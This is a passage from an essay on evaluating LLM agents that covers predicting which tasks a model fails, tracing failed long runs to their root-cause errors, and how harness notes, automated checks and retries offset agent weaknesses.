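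This design is better suited to the problem because it predicts which questions a given model will get wrong. A model's size can improve its overall performance, but size alone does not explain why it answers one question and fails another. The evidence is still insufficient for evaluating agents, because no scale measures inhibitory control or set-shifting, and the tasks were questions rather than long runs with tools.

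Researchers could apply the same method to time horizons by rating long tasks for executive demands. They could, for instance, mark the tasks whose instructions forbid the usual way of doing the job. Suppose two agents each complete 60 per cent of ordinary two-hour tasks, but on the marked tasks one falls to 30 per cent and the other stays at 60. If the first agent had already done worse on a short conflict test, that test would have predicted a drop that the time horizon could not.

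### Tracing a failed run to its cause

Another way to study the link is to work backwards from long runs that failed. *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu et al., 2025) does this with runs from household tasks in a text simulation, online shopping and general questions that require tools. It sorts errors into five groups: memory, reflection, planning, action and problems with the surrounding system.

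Counting these errors would not show what caused the failures, because one early mistake can produce many later ones. If an agent misremembers a delivery date, it may make a reasonable plan for the wrong day and carry it out perfectly. Zhu and colleagues therefore look for the error that caused each failure, give the agent feedback about it and let it try again. This improved success by up to 26 per cent relative to the agents' earlier results.

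Such an intervention is better evidence than a label, but the feedback could also help by giving the agent hints it would not normally have. A fair control would be a second attempt with feedback about a harmless step. This control matters because agents can succeed despite their errors, as the research agents often did.

Researchers may also label the same error differently. One might classify Sonnet's mistaken delivery as a memory error, because Sonnet had the date in its records. Another might call it a reflection error, because Sonnet didn't reconsider when the stock was missing. Neither label closely matches what the n-back or card sorting measures. To link error types to test scores, researchers would have to show that agents with many errors of one type also do badly on a particular short test, after controlling for general ability.

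### When a harness makes up for a weakness

Even a real weakness may not affect an agent's work if the harness compensates for it, most simply with notes. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness kept its reasoning between moves, so an evaluator who tried only the standard harness would have greatly underestimated what the agent could do. But notes also preserve mistakes, so an agent that records a false delivery date will read the same false date later.

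Checks can catch a mistake whatever its cause. For the program that had to become faster without changing its output format, a short test could compare the formats after every edit and fail if they differed, whether the agent had forgotten the instruction or fallen back on a habit. However, someone has to think of the requirement in advance and be able to express it as a test.

Retries help most when failures are random. If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt and a reliable check accepts the first success, three attempts raise its success rate to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours suggest a smaller gain. If it always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and has a 50 per cent chance on the rest, its overall success rate is 50 per cent with one attempt per task and 62.5 per cent with three. More retries cannot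 raise that rate above 67 per cent.

To succeed at tasks it always fails, the agent would need something new on the next attempt, such as a different method, more information or another model. The harness also has to detect success. It can do this for a program by running tests, but if the task is to design a useful evaluation, a person has to judge each new design.

Even a clear failure message does not always make an agent change course, since some of Ye's agents kept calling broken tools after receiving one. A harness could have switched tools for these agents, but only if its developer had foreseen the problem.
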